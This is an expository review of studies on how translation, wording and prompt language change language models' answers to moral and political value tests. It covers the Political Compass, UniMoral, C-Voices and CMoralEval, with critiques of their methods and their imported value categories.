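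But six other shifts became robust only with DeepL's wording, and some individual results changed considerably. The table shows six shifts, and a positive number means the model was further to the right, or more authoritarian, in the first language than in the second. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the team reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by using DeepL to translate it into German and back.

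| Model and scale | Languages | Official | DeepL | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish, English | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | French, English | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o, economic | French, English | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| Mistral Large, economic | Spanish, English | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Mistral Large, social | French, English | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |
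| Qwen-2.5, economic | Spanish, French | −0.31 | +1.06 | −0.97 |

On the official questionnaires, Qwen-2.5 scored about equally left-wing in Spanish and French. On the DeepL translations it scored clearly further right in Spanish, and on the reworded versions it scored further left again. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared with the rewording. Even within English, rewording moved four of the five models to the right on the economic scale, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The models answered the different versions in separate sessions, so part of these changes may be chance.

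The team also tried a different political test. The models' scores still changed with the language, but often in different ways. For example, GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish did not reappear.

### How conclusions can change when correlations are high

The answers to two translations can differ more than a correlation of 0.95 suggests. If a model strongly agrees with some statements and strongly disagrees with others, the correlation will be high as long as both translations preserve that broad pattern. Correlation is also unaffected by a change that shifts every answer equally, so if DeepL's wording raised every answer by a quarter of a point, the correlation would be exactly 1.

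The final score does include such changes. Each answer to an economic statement contributes a certain number of points, and the score combines the contributions from 18 statements:

economic score = (sum of contributions) / 8 + 0.38

If every contribution rises by 0.25, the score rises by 18 × 0.25 / 8, or about 0.56. This is a small change on a 20-point scale, but in English two models were on average only 0.58 points apart on the economic scale. Subtracting the official results from DeepL's gives an average change of 0.57 points in a model's economic score, so changing the translation could easily reverse the order of two typical models.

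On the economic scale, the official Spanish questionnaire reversed the English order of four of the ten possible pairs of models. DeepL's version reversed five, only three of which were also reversed in the official version. Some models scored so close together that their order may have been mostly chance, but a published ranking might not show this.

Obvious changes of meaning explain only part of the difference between languages. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues flagged ten statements in the official Spanish version whose meaning differed from the English. These made up 16 percent of the questionnaire and accounted for 17 percent of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic scale and 22 percent on the social scale. The flagged statements had only slightly more effect than the others, and leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust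 shift.

A model can also answer two translations alike because both make the same questionable choice. If both used *vergüenza* for "shame", the model's answers would probably correlate highly, even though Spanish students rarely use that word about a thief. Comparing translations shows how much the choice between them matters, but not how far both are from the original.

### Finding moral values in Chinese text

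Researchers can also translate in the other direction. They can collect Chinese text instead of giving a model a questionnaire, translate the text into English, and use an English program to detect its moral foundations. *Beyond English* (Cheng and Hale, 2026) compared this approach with language models that could read the Chinese directly and with a Chinese list of moral words. Researchers usually make such lists by translating an English list and adding local words.

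The table shows how well each method matched Chinese speakers' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One set of texts consisted of moral scenarios that 202 Chinese people wrote to illustrate the foundations, and the other came mostly from news websites.

| Method | Written scenarios | News sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Google Translate, then the English program Mformer | 0.69 | 0.47 |
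| Chinese word list | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| XLM-T, a multilingual model trained on English examples | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on English examples and their Chinese translations | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The word list and Llama gave no moral label to many of the texts, so the comparison isn't completely even. Still, the models that read Chinese did much better on the news sentences, which are closer to what a researcher would find outside a laboratory. Machine translation also helped in training, raising Llama's score on the news sentences from 0.65 with English examples alone to 0.74 with their Chinese translations added.

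On translated news, Mformer scored 0.72 for care but only 0.21 for loyalty, slightly below the 0.23 expected from random guessing. Cheng and Hale see this as a sign that translation had removed a lot of cultural meaning, but their own figures suggest that translation wasn't the only problem. Mformer scored 0.71 for loyalty on the written scenarios, which Google had also translated, and only 0.31 on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which needed no machine translation. The low score on the news probably also reflects what Chinese people count as loyalty. In a sample of Mformer's and Llama's mistakes, Chinese readers tended to choose "loyalty" for cases involving the government, while Llama chose "authority" or "fairness".

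The sample included some clear translation losses. Google gave a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for staging an accident to get compensation, so the reference to fraud was lost. It also translated an expression for favoring someone as "look towards", so a sentence about partiality became one about where somebody was looking.

Filial piety caused a different problem. Chinese readers tended to label examples of it "authority", while language models often labeled them only "care". This disagreement resembles the distinction between authoritarian and reciprocal filial piety. Translation can't have caused it, because the models had read the original Chinese. A researcher who checked the models' labels against English speakers' labels might never have noticed the disagreement.

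### What bilingual reviewers can tell

Human reviewers can catch some of what similarity scores miss. For *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate survey questions about values into Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Three bilingual reviewers for each language rated 100 of the translations from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("excellent"). The average rating was 4.72 for Persian, 4.54 for Turkish and 4.29 for Arabic.

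The reviewers' instructions were unusually relevant to moral words. Reviewers had to judge whether people would respond to the translation as they would to the English, and whether terms such as "tolerance" and "thrift" had the best available equivalents. But the paper reports only an overall rating for each language, so readers can't tell how well the culturally loaded terms were translated. Arabic's average of 4.29 could mean that nearly every question was good, or that five of the hundred were unusable and the other 95 averaged 4.46.

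The reviewers also saw the English next to each translation. A reviewer who has just read "honor" knows what the question is supposed to be about, and may not notice that *namus* would make other readers think of sex. Asking reviewers to predict how people would respond is sensible, but it doesn't replace asking people who have seen only the translation, as researchers did in the German experiment on "neighborhood".

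### How large is the effect?

For ordinary items, the best estimate comes from comparing two effects in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results. Replacing the official Spanish or French translation with DeepL's changed a model's score by an average of 0.42 points across both scales, while switching from English to either official translation changed it by 1.37 points. GPT-3.5's very large shift in French inflates the second figure. Without that model, the averages are 0.38 and 0.98. The choice of translation therefore mattered about 30 to 40 percent as much as the choice of language. That effect is too small to explain the largest differences between languages, but large enough to create or remove a small one.

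This was an easy test for machine translation. English, French and Spanish share much of their political vocabulary, and translation programs have learned from enormous amounts of text in all three. Many of the statements concern markets, redistribution and the role of the state, for which all three have established terms. A translator looking for a Turkish or Urdu word for honor has no such established equivalent to use.

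None of these studies measured how translation affects words for honor, shame or filial duty. No published experiment seems to have given models the same moral item in translations that differ only in such a word. Cheng and Hale's examples of filial piety come closest, but they concern how models label Chinese text rather than how models answer a translated question.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by giving a model the three Turkish versions of the question about Elif, with *onur*, *şeref* and *namus*, a few hundred times each. If its average answers differed by two or three points on the five-point scale, the effect of a single word would be far larger than the results for political statements suggest. If they hardly differed, the model would be responding mainly to the story, and researchers would have less reason to worry about which word the translator chose.

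## When a model's moral answers change with the language, what has caused the change?

That experiment would change a single word, but most studies of models change the whole language. Several things then change at once, and any of them could explain a difference in the answers.

Suppose a model says in English that Elif did no damage to her family's honor, and in Turkish that she damaged it badly. The table lists five possible causes, with a way to test for each.

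| Possible cause | What might have happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The translator used *namus* for "honor" | Try another translation |
| Language of the story | A Turkish text about a daughter leaving home has different associations for the model | Change the story's language but keep the reasoning in English |
| Language of reasoning | The model works through the case in Turkish and gives the parents' wishes more weight | Keep the story the same and change the language of reasoning |
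| Weaker skill | The model misunderstands the Turkish or gives an unusable answer | Ask Turkish questions that have known answers |
| Learned values | Turkish texts in the training data judge such daughters more harshly | Compare the answers with those of Turkish speakers |

"Reasoning" here means the text that many current models write before they answer. The causes can also combine. For example, a model might have learned harsher judgments from Turkish texts but apply them only when it reasons in Turkish.

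### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separates the language a story is written in from the language a model reasons in. The team used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. Language models translated the posts into Chinese and the stories into English. The tested models then judged every post and story in both languages, with instructions to reason in either English or Chinese.

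Only nine of the thirteen models completed all four combinations. Two of the others did not reason in Chinese, and two produced no separate reasoning text.

The table shows how often Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, decided that the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
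| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare only Ernie's all-English and all-Chinese results, and show a drop of 24 points from the first to the second. The other two cells show that nearly all of this change comes with the reasoning instruction. Changing only the instruction moves the result by 21.2 points in the first row and 26.5 in the second, an average of 23.85. Changing only the story's language moves it by 2.5 points in the first column and 2.8 in the second, an average of 2.65.

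Ernie was an extreme case. The next table gives averages for all nine models, measured in two ways.

| | Changing the story's language | Changing the reasoning instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "wrong" verdicts, Reddit stories | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Change in the share of "wrong" verdicts, Chinese stories | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Individual verdicts that changed, Reddit stories | 18.3% | 17.8% |
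| Individual verdicts that changed, Chinese stories | 16.1% | 13.1% |

The paper's main conclusion, that the language of reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story, rests on the first two rows. The last two rows don't support it. The story's language changed at least as many verdicts as the instruction about which language to reason in, but the changes largely canceled out. For example, if ten verdicts change from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten others change the opposite way, twenty verdicts have changed but the overall share of "wrong" verdicts is the same. Instructions to reason in Chinese more often pushed verdicts towards leniency.

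### What the instruction controlled

The instruction also described the model as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the same for English, so it gave the model a role to play as well as a language.

Ernie often took on the role without changing the language it reasoned in. When the story was in Chinese and the instruction asked for English reasoning, Ernie complied for 37 percent of the Reddit stories and for none of the stories from the Chinese collection. Yet on the Chinese collection, it found the writer in the wrong 43.6 percent of the time with the English instruction and 31.5 percent with the Chinese one. The language of reasoning can't explain this gap if Ernie never switched to English. The role is a more likely cause, or perhaps the language of the final answer.

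The comparison is fairer among the six models that followed this instruction more than 90 percent of the time. For them, the instruction changed the share of "wrong" verdicts by 5.2 percentage points and the story's language changed it by 3.5, so the ratio of the two effects falls from two to about one and a half.

The team also repeated the Reddit test with eight of the models and new translations from Google Translate. The average effects were again about two to one, at 7.8 and 3.4 points. But three models, DeepSeek, Ernie and Nemotron, accounted for the difference. For the other five, both effects averaged 3.3 points.

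In a small follow-up with 30 stories, three models were told to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. Ernie's verdicts then differed from its English ones in 37 percent of cases, down from 50 percent. Claude's figure fell from 11.5 to 7.7 percent, probably a difference of one story. This is too little evidence to show how much of the effect a model can remove when asked.

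### When the translation moves the story to China

The translating models' instructions let them adapt stories to the culture of the new language. In one Reddit post, the writer watches YouTube clips and texts someone. In the Chinese version, the writer watches videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and sends a WeChat link. Another post complains about a sister-in-law who lives at home while her mother pays her bills. In Chinese she is about sixty and "lies flat", a popular expression for giving up on ambition and hard work, but the quoted English mentions neither.

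Changing the "language of the story" could therefore also change its content. With the original translations, the models were on average 5.6 points more lenient in an all-Chinese test than in an all-English one, but with Google's translations they were only 2.6 points more lenient. The team's own test shows that the gap between these figures could be due to chance, but one would also expect such a gap if free translation had caused part of the shift.

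Some answers refer to Chinese customs directly. In one post, a woman who has taken in her sister's family asks her sister and brother-in-law to stop showering together. The English verdict is that she was wrong, because the couple had disturbed nobody. The Chinese verdict is that she was within her rights, because sharing a shower can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English post suggests that the family is Chinese. The model may have used the language as a clue to where these people live, as a human adviser might. If so, it was judging a different situation by the same values.

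The team found little sign that the models' priorities changed with the language. It estimated how strongly each moral foundation predicted a harsh verdict, and the foundations ranked similarly in the all-English and all-Chinese tests, with an average correlation of 0.88. Mostly, the models became more lenient overall. However, language models had rated which foundations each story involved, so the estimates depend on those ratings.

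### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested more languages but did not separate the effect of the language a model reads from the effect of the language it reasons in. Each prompt was entirely in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish, and the model was supposed to reason in the same language.

Besides the translated tests, they used UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas that each offer two possible actions. Speakers of each language had chosen between the actions, and the majority's choice became the reference answer for that language. A model answering in Hindi therefore did well if it agreed with most Hindi speakers.

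The scores are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For each possible answer, precision is how often it was correct when the model chose it, and recall is how often the model chose it when it was the reference answer.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that speakers preferred the first action in six of ten dilemmas and the second in the other four. A model chooses the first action seven times, matching the speakers in five, and the second action three times, matching them in two. For the first action, precision is 5/7 and recall is 5/6, so F1 is 0.77. For the second, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.57. The average of the two F1 scores, weighted by six and four, is 0.69. If the two answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5, and always choosing the same answer scores 0.33.

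The table gives the average UniMoral score of all 13 models and the scores of three of them. The models ranged in size from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
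| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The average score for Hindi is no better than a model would get by always choosing the same action, and Gemma's 0.13 is much worse than guessing. To score that low with readable answers, a model would have to choose the action that Hindi speakers rejected in nearly every dilemma. Even a model with very different values would agree with them more often than that. Unusable replies are a more likely explanation. The models had to answer in a strict computer-readable format, and one of the paper's examples includes a Hindi reply with no readable verdict. If the team counted such replies as wrong, scores would fall far below 0.5.

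### How native is UniMoral?

Farid and colleagues conclude that translation is not the main cause of the differences. As part of their evidence, they checked meaning by taking random samples of ten scenarios, turning every language version into a LaBSE vector and plotting the results. Versions of the same scenario appeared close together, so it is unlikely that the program often turned one story into a completely different one. But a plot like this would hardly show whether a word had been translated with a partial equivalent such as *bu daode*.

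They also point out that the models did no better in Chinese than in other languages on CMoralEval, which was originally in Chinese. But even the best average on that test was about 0.51, so the models were close to guessing in every language, and the test was unlikely to reveal an advantage.

The main argument from Farid's team is that English also came first on UniMoral, which they describe as native in all six languages. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) explain how they made UniMoral in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* A language model wrote some of the dilemmas in English and rewrote others from English-language Reddit posts. SeamlessM4T-v2, which Farid's team also used for its translated tests, then translated them all into the other five languages. People checked the translations, but only the human answers are native.

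One dilemma, which Kumar and Jurgens print in three languages, shows what could get past that check. Kevin, a police officer, has orders to arrest his cousin but finds the evidence weak and begins to doubt his cousin's guilt. He can make the arrest or hold off and investigate further. The Chinese scenario calls the cousin *tangxiong*, an older male cousin on the father's side, but the first action uses *biaoxiongdi*, which means cousins through a mother or an aunt. "Guilt" is translated as *zui'e*, which is closer to "evil". The second action, as printed, mentions only the risks and omits both holding off and investigating.

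If Chinese participants read that version, they chose between an arrest and a list of dangers, so the results are native speakers' answers to a badly translated question.

The reference answers can also be unstable because only three people judged each dilemma. If 60 percent of a language's speakers preferred one action, a majority of three randomly chosen speakers would still prefer the other about 35 percent of the time.

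Even so, Farid and colleagues are probably right that mistranslation did not cause most of the gap between English and Hindi. The best evidence is that two Llama models they tested scored about the same in both languages (0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.70 in Hindi and 0.72 in English for a larger model). These models were given the same Hindi dilemmas as Gemma, so most of the dilemmas must have been clear enough to answer. The comparison of official and machine translations of the Political Compass also suggests that translation explains only part of such differences.

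If one model could predict Hindi speakers' answers and another could not, the obvious explanation would be that the second is worse at the task in Hindi. The low scores in UniMoral are therefore better evidence that the models lack skill than that they hold different values.

### Why did Care stop mattering?

Translated and native tests in the study also seem to give different results about which moral values affect models' answers. On the translated tests, the researchers measured how strongly the words of each scenario suggested care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Across 264,897 decisions, words associated with care made a model more likely to call an action permissible in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, but not in Hindi or Spanish. On UniMoral, care had no significant effect in any of the six languages.

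However, the two analyses measured different things. For UniMoral, "care" meant the MFQ-2 care scores of the people who judged a dilemma, and the models were not given those scores.

The models also had to make a different kind of decision. Calling an action permissible means the same thing in every item, but in UniMoral the models choose between two actions, and the more caring action may come first in one dilemma and second in the next. If the analysis recorded only whether a model chose the first or the second action, as the description suggests, there is no reason to expect care to have a consistent effect. UniMoral also has only 194 dilemmas per language, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

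Even the first result depends on translation. The researchers measured care with an English word list, which they translated with the same program before native speakers checked doubtful entries. When they translated the lists back into English, the average similarity to the original was 0.81 for Hindi and 0.68 for Arabic. A missing effect in Hindi or Spanish could mean that the translated list lacked some of the words those languages use to express care.

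### Eight languages without machine translation

Another way to rule out machine translation as the cause is to use questions translated by people. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave more than thirty models some of the questions from their Multilingual European Value Survey, which human translators had put into eight European languages.

The title refers to two ways a model might behave. It might act like a polyglot, who expresses one set of opinions in several languages, or like a multitude of people who each speak one language and have their own opinions.

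To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a model chooses "agree" in French and "disagree" in German. The difference means little if the model also changes its French answer when the options come in a different order. Labat and colleagues therefore varied the order of the options, the symbols that labeled them and the last character of the prompt.

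Larger models with extra training in following instructions were more consistent overall, but their consistency depended heavily on the question. Every model gave the same answer in every version of some questions, while answers to others were split. The consistent, instruction-trained models all seemed to answer differently depending on the language, but only on certain questions.

This is stronger evidence that language affects some answers than a machine-translated test can give. It also means that an average over all the questions would be misleading, since language makes a difference on only a few of them. But human translation does not rule out wording as a cause. The Spanish word for "loyalty" that suggested sexual faithfulness was also a human translator's choice. Someone would have to examine the language-specific answers question by question to find out whether such words explain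 them.

### Do models answer like speakers of the language?

If a model had learned the values of a language's speakers from their texts, its answers in that language should resemble theirs. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. Each model answered the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The researchers asked the questions in English or Chinese, and told the model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality.

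The team then compared each model's answers with those of individual people, about 500 per country for the MFQ-2 and more than 2,300 per country for the World Values Survey. It measured how similar the answers were with cosine similarity, after rescaling the ratings so that a general tendency to rate high or low would not affect the result.

All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, the average similarity was 0.30 higher for Americans. For Chinese models the gap was only 0.03 smaller. Using the language of a person's country instead of the other language raised the similarity by about 0.04, and giving the model that person's nationality had almost the same effect.

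This comparison is less vulnerable to bad wording than most, because the main analysis compared people's answers with models' answers in the same language. If the Chinese version used a partial equivalent, Chinese participants presumably responded to it too.

On the MFQ-2, the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Part of the models' apparent closeness to Americans could therefore come from how answers vary within each country. This variation can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in similarity to the two groups was larger for every model than for the Chinese average. Still, answers that are closer to Americans' don't mean that a model has adopted a general American outlook.

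*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with speakers of each language correcting the translations. Changing the language changed the answers, but asking a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective brought its answers closer to those of that country's respondents than using the country's language did. Combining the two brought them no closer than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

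These results count against the idea that a model holds a separate set of values for each language and reveals it when prompted in that language. Models seem to have some knowledge of what people in different countries think, and they can draw on it as well when prompted in English as in the local language. The idea was also too simple. The Hong Kong students who answered in Chinese used *bu daode* quite differently from people in Beijing, so a model that had learned from Chinese texts would not have had a single Chinese pattern to copy.

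### Which texts do the answers resemble?

Farid and colleagues looked more directly at training data, using OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model whose developers have published its training texts. They searched those texts for exact phrases from the model's answers. About 3 percent of the words matched in English, and the figures for other languages were similarly low, so the model was not simply copying moral judgments.

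The matching web pages were usually in the language of the answer, including 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. Few of the most frequent pages look like sources of a community's moral traditions. They include essay-writing services for students and a website about the video game industry for Chinese, and a dictionary entry for "whip" for Spanish. For Arabic and Hindi, most of the top ten pages were in English. However, a matching phrase only shows where similar wording occurs, and the texts that shaped a judgment may share no phrases with it.

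The study also reports that in five of the six languages, one model's explanations relied mainly on utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their effects on people's well-being. In Hindi, they relied most on duties. The prompts may partly explain the similarity between the other five languages, because some prompts named a theory and one told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics.

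### Concepts inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model, where each word or idea is represented by a pattern of numbers. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar et al., 2023) compared the patterns for pride and shame in English and Japanese. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to value pride more than Japanese people do, and that Japanese people are more accepting of shame. The patterns did not reflect this difference, and the models of the time seemed to treat the Japanese words much like their English translations.

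Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues reached a somewhat different result the same year. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* found that models did represent the morality of actions differently in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, but that these differences did not reliably match how people's opinions differ between countries. So when a model represents morality differently in two languages, the difference does not necessarily reflect one between cultures.

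Later, researchers at Anthropic studied how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Much of the model's internal activity for "small" and for "opposite" was the same in all three languages, while other activity tracked which language the answer should be in. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with the activity for "hot", the model produced the word for "cold" in the right language.

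In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar arrangement for factual questions. Models used concepts largely shared across languages through most of their processing, then moved to a particular language near the end. Sometimes they had the right answer in the shared form but got it wrong in that last step. This is one way weaker skill in a language could change an answer without changing the underlying concept.

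Moral words may lack the close equivalents that "small" has in French and Chinese. If a model uses one shared concept for "shame" and *vergüenza*, that concept is probably nearer to the English word, since most models learn from much more English than Spanish. The model would then answer consistently in both languages because it misunderstood the Spanish word.

Researchers could test a model with the stories that Kollareth and colleagues gave to students. When a story described an immoral act, students in Madrid rated *vergüenza* only about half as high as students in Boston rated shame. If a model gave ratings like the Boston students' in both languages, it would pass an ordinary consistency test, although its Spanish ratings would be far higher than those of the students in Madrid.

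## What do tests built on imported value categories leave out?

A translated questionnaire has the same questions as the original, so it omits whatever the original omits, however good the translation is. A model might use *vergüenza* exactly as students in Madrid do, but a test with no question about shame would not detect this.

Tests built on imported value categories can lack items on some kinds of conduct, which is a different problem from items changing meaning in translation. Buchtel's students in Shanghai most often gave littering and spitting as examples of *bu daode* behavior, but none of the 36 items in MFQ-2 is about either. Even a flawless Chinese version would produce scores for loyalty and purity but no information about how people judge littering or spitting.

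The usual checks don't help. Neither back-translation nor a test of measurement invariance can flag a question that nobody wrote.

### How categories get into a test

Researchers often start from a list of values and write test items for each one. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, reports that a large body of work on the morality of models applies moral foundations theory, mainly through its questionnaires, vignettes and word list. Such tests can only produce scores for the foundations included in the theory.

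Researchers can also apply a list of values later, when they sort answers that people gave freely. They leave anything that fits no category unsorted or put it in the nearest one. For example, Cheng and Hale's Chinese readers had no label for filial piety, so they tended to call it "authority".

Or researchers may pair a local value with a category from the list and use only the category from then on.

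### *Ren* as benevolence

In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a way of writing instructions that make a language model express several values at once. One of the sets of values they tested, which they called "Confucianism", consisted of four of Schwartz's ten values, chosen by matching them with five traditional Confucian virtues.

| Virtue | Description in the paper | Schwartz's value |
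|---|---|---|
| *Ren* | Loving others, starting with respect for family | Benevolence |
| *Yi* | A disposition to do good, and the judgment to apply virtues well | Conformity |
| *Li* | Ritual and proper social behavior | Tradition |
| *Zhi* | The ability to recognize what is right and fair | Security |
| *Xin* | A consistent and reliable commitment to reality | Security |

According to the paper, *ren* "is equivalent to" benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for the welfare of people with whom one has frequent personal contact. The two overlap a good deal, since Confucians also start with the family. But the Confucian philosopher Mencius wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that this feeling is the beginning of *ren*. The onlooker need not know the child. In Schwartz's scheme, concern for strangers belongs to universalism, which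 Jiang and colleagues put in a different set called "modern liberalism". A model that urged people to save the child could therefore score as more liberal without scoring as more Confucian.

*Yi* is a worse match for conformity, which Schwartz defines as holding back from actions that would upset others or violate social expectations. The paper itself describes *yi* as more than following rules. In the *Xiaojing*, the wrongdoing that a son must oppose is *bu yi*, contrary to *yi*, and a son who upset his father by opposing it would be unlikely to score high on conformity.

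"Benevolence" is the standard English translation of *ren*, but using it here also brought in Schwartz's definition of the word. Two language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the replies conformed to the chosen values. A high rating shows that the method can combine benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, which is mostly what Jiang and colleagues wanted to know, but it is poor evidence that the replies were Confucian.

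### Twelve official values

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Chinese list instead. Its dataset, C-Voices, covers the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. Four are for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). Each item is a dilemma in which one option upholds an official value and the other sacrifices it for something else.

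The official list doesn't specify what each value conflicts with. To find opposing values, the team matched the list to Schwartz's scheme, which shows which goals conflict. Four values had a single counterpart, and seven corresponded to a group of Schwartz's values. Prosperity, meaning the nation's economic and military strength, had no counterpart. Schwartz's list includes "wealth", but as something people want for themselves, and "national security", which covers protection from enemies but not economic growth. It has no obvious place for a person's willingness to take a pay cut to make their country richer.

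Some of the other eleven matches also lose much of the original value's meaning. C-Voices defines democracy as public participation in government and collective decisions, but its listed counterparts include creativity, independence and choosing one's own goals. The only counterpart listed for "rule of law" is "social order", which a dictator can maintain without obeying any law.

Even "freedom", which looks like the safest match, can mean different things in the two tests. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but might damage wildlife habitats. Building them counts as the "freedom" option, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path. Schwartz's self-direction is about a person's own thoughts and actions. A researcher who compared a model's "freedom" scores on the two tests would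 partly be comparing personal liberty with the powers of a county.

Prosperity has no counterpart in Schwartz's list, but this did little harm here because the team kept it in the dataset and compared it with alternatives such as isolation and personal enrichment. If they had written their items from Schwartz's list, the test would have left prosperity out.

### What C-Voices found

A DeepSeek model wrote the dilemmas for C-Voices in Chinese, using topics from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Two graduate students approved 14,400 of the 19,200 drafts. The team had the approved dilemmas translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and one student per language checked the translations. C-Voices is therefore also a translated test in five of its six languages, and its imported categories come from the Chinese state.

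Four fairly small models rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the option upholding the official value resembled the choice they would make. The table shows their average ratings in four of the languages, apparently converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
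| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Responses from the two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, changed little with the language. Mistral's average was 28 points lower in Chinese than in Russian, and Llama was notably less supportive in Arabic. Asked about the resorts, Mistral gave the "freedom" option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. When explaining its answers, it put wildlife ahead of growth in Chinese but praised local autonomy and development in Russian. Xu and colleagues chose Mistral for this example because it was so sensitive to language, and the other models may well have been steadier.

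In a separate measure, Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two options. Its probability of choosing the official value was about 62 percent in each of the four languages in the table. This probability was highest for justice, at about 70 percent, and lowest for freedom and democracy, at 55 to 58 percent.

High scores don't show that a model has adopted China's official values. The alternatives to those values include racial superiority, nepotism and the abuse of power, which a model could reject without any Chinese influence.

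The scores also don't measure how close a model's values are to those of Chinese people. China's ruling party chose the twelve words, and they don't necessarily match what people bring up when they discuss morality. The Beijing students in Buchtel's study brought up unfilial behavior unprompted, but none of C-Voices's definitions of the twelve values mentions parents.

### Tests written from local material

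Other researchers have started from local texts. *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) turns Chinese television programs and newspaper stories into multiple-choice questions. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) collects public statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compiles a very large collection of short rules about how to behave and generates test questions from them.

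| | CMoralEval | CIVICS | C-VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 833 episodes of a program about morality, and 229 moral problems from newspapers and academic papers | 699 statements from governments, civil rights groups, news agencies and similar sources | 257,609 rules from Chinese texts and two English-language collections |
| Categories | Five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation | Labels drawn from international human rights documents | The twelve official values, divided into 50 narrower ones |
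| Source of the answers | Students and experts who applied the five principles | No reference answers | The rules themselves |

None of these tests is fully native. For CMoralEval, ChatGPT-3.5 drafted the scenes and answer options. It also drafted the moral rule behind each question, using instructions that included examples from Social Chemistry 101, an English-language collection. Fifteen students and three experts checked the results. The "correct" answer is the one they thought consistent with the five principles, and the team did not survey the Chinese public.

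Most of the 26 Chinese models in the original study scored close to 33 percent, the score expected from random guessing. Models have since improved considerably, and Wu and colleagues report 81.5 percent for Qwen3-8B.

CIVICS has the most natural wording, since people wrote the statements for a local audience and native or near-native speakers selected them. But Pistilli and colleagues chose the topics, which were immigration, social welfare, surrogacy, disability rights and LGBTQI rights. CIVICS would include an argument about what children owe their parents only if it touched on one of these topics. Five of the researchers, all living in the United States, Britain or the European Union, then labeled each statement with the rights and values it expressed.

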